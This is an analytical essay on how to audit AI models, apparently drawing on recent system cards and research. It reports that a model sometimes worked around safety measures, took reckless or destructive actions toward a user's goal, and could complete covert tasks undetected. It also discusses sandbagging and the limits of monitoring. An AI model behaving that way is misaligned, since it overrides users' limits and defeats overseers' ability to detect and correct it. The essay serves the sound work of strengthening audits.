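AI companies report much of their audit evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception. The monitoring did find rare cases in which the model worked around safety measures, so it could evidently detect some kinds of misconduct. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its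 written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sandbagging or strategic deception is less reassuring when a model is better at concealment, because monitoring is less likely to detect them.

The card discusses possible blind spots in its automated audit and places its analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. The card Anthropic published in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 draws a more direct conclusion from such analyses. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability indicates the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". But the activations might instead reflect the presence of a destructive action, whether or not it breaks a rule. One could test this by comparing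 activations during forbidden deletions with those during deletions the user had clearly authorised.

Claims of this kind are hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Mythos 5 report using interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools, but a warning doesn't show how often a tool is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues propose measuring the error rate on similar questions that an experiment can settle, though they admit that the results may not carry over to the original questions.

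### Lan and colleagues' proposal

A single audit report also has no obvious place for later findings. Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to add "continuous reviewing" to ordinary peer review. They propose a public platform where anyone could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms or partial results and attach them to the claims they concern. Much of this knowledge is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers and auditors are unlikely to find it.

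The platform would also host draft guidelines, such as a rule to run a particular test on every circuit. Researchers would argue for and against each one, using experiments as evidence, and professional auditors could adopt the guidelines that survive this debate. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, including minimum reporting standards for certain genetics experiments and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence.

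The third component Lan and colleagues suggest would trace each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on, down to an individual plot. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. AI agents would do much of the tracing and rerun code, and humans would check their work. Lan and colleagues also suggest giving claims a probability that updates automatically. This could make guesses look precise, because someone still has to judge how strongly each experiment supports each claim.

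The proposal deals well with selective reporting because it gives researchers a place to post failed tests and a public record of their contributions. It would do less to prevent bias in the choice of tests. Researchers who favour the same explanation could fill the platform with tests it was bound to pass, unless the guidelines called for tests where a rival explanation predicts a different result. Lan and colleagues have not yet tried the platform, and they acknowledge that it depends on people taking part.

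### The cost, and the risk of ticking boxes

The sandbagging game allowed 240 person-hours over its two phases for five models, not counting the work of preparing them. Few auditors could spend that long on every question. But listing rival hypotheses, writing down predictions and reporting failures take hours at most, so a small budget is a poor reason to skip them. A second team and a set of blind models are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for findings that could change whether or how a company releases a model. Several auditors can share one set of blind models if its owner replaces models whose faults have become known.

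Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct answers to the test itself, which removed sandbagging every time in their experiments. After this training, knowing whether the model had been sandbagging is less important. The researchers caution that sandbagging that arises in other ways may be harder to remove.

A more serious objection is that auditors may go through the steps without changing how they think. The trained intelligence analysts skipped steps, and the preregistered psychology studies reported as many positive results as the others. Lan and colleagues expect the same problem and want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and only one part of judging a study. It also helps to have an outsider control the steps that are easiest to fake. An auditor can invent a weak rival hypothesis just to reject it, but cannot easily fake a verdict on models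 whose labels someone else holds.

### Questions for an outside reader

Readers without access to the model can still examine the report. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were. *Position* proposes that authors making a claim about a model's internals say whether the claim is causal, state how the evidence supports it and under which assumptions, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. An outside reader could use this advice and the steps of the protocol to ask the following questions.

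1. What exactly does the report conclude, and which result would have led to the opposite conclusion?
2. Which other explanations did the auditors consider, and which test separated each one from the favoured explanation?
3. Who held the predictions, exclusion rules and stopping rule before testing began, and what did the auditors change afterwards?
4. How many runs did they exclude, for what reasons, and would the conclusion survive if those runs counted?
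5. Did they test the final claim on cases that had no part in suggesting it?
6. What did the internal tools add to an equally well-funded investigation that only questioned the model?
7. If a claim is about the cause of a behaviour, did the auditors intervene, and which assumption did they try to break?
8. Who tried to refute the finding, with what access and budget, and what do they still dispute?
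9. On how many faulty and sound models did the auditors try the same methods without knowing which were which, and how often were they wrong in each group?
10. How did those models acquire their faults, and why should real faults be as easy to find?
11. Which tests failed or found nothing, and where can a reader see them?
12. If the report says that the auditors found no fault, how likely were they to find one that was there?
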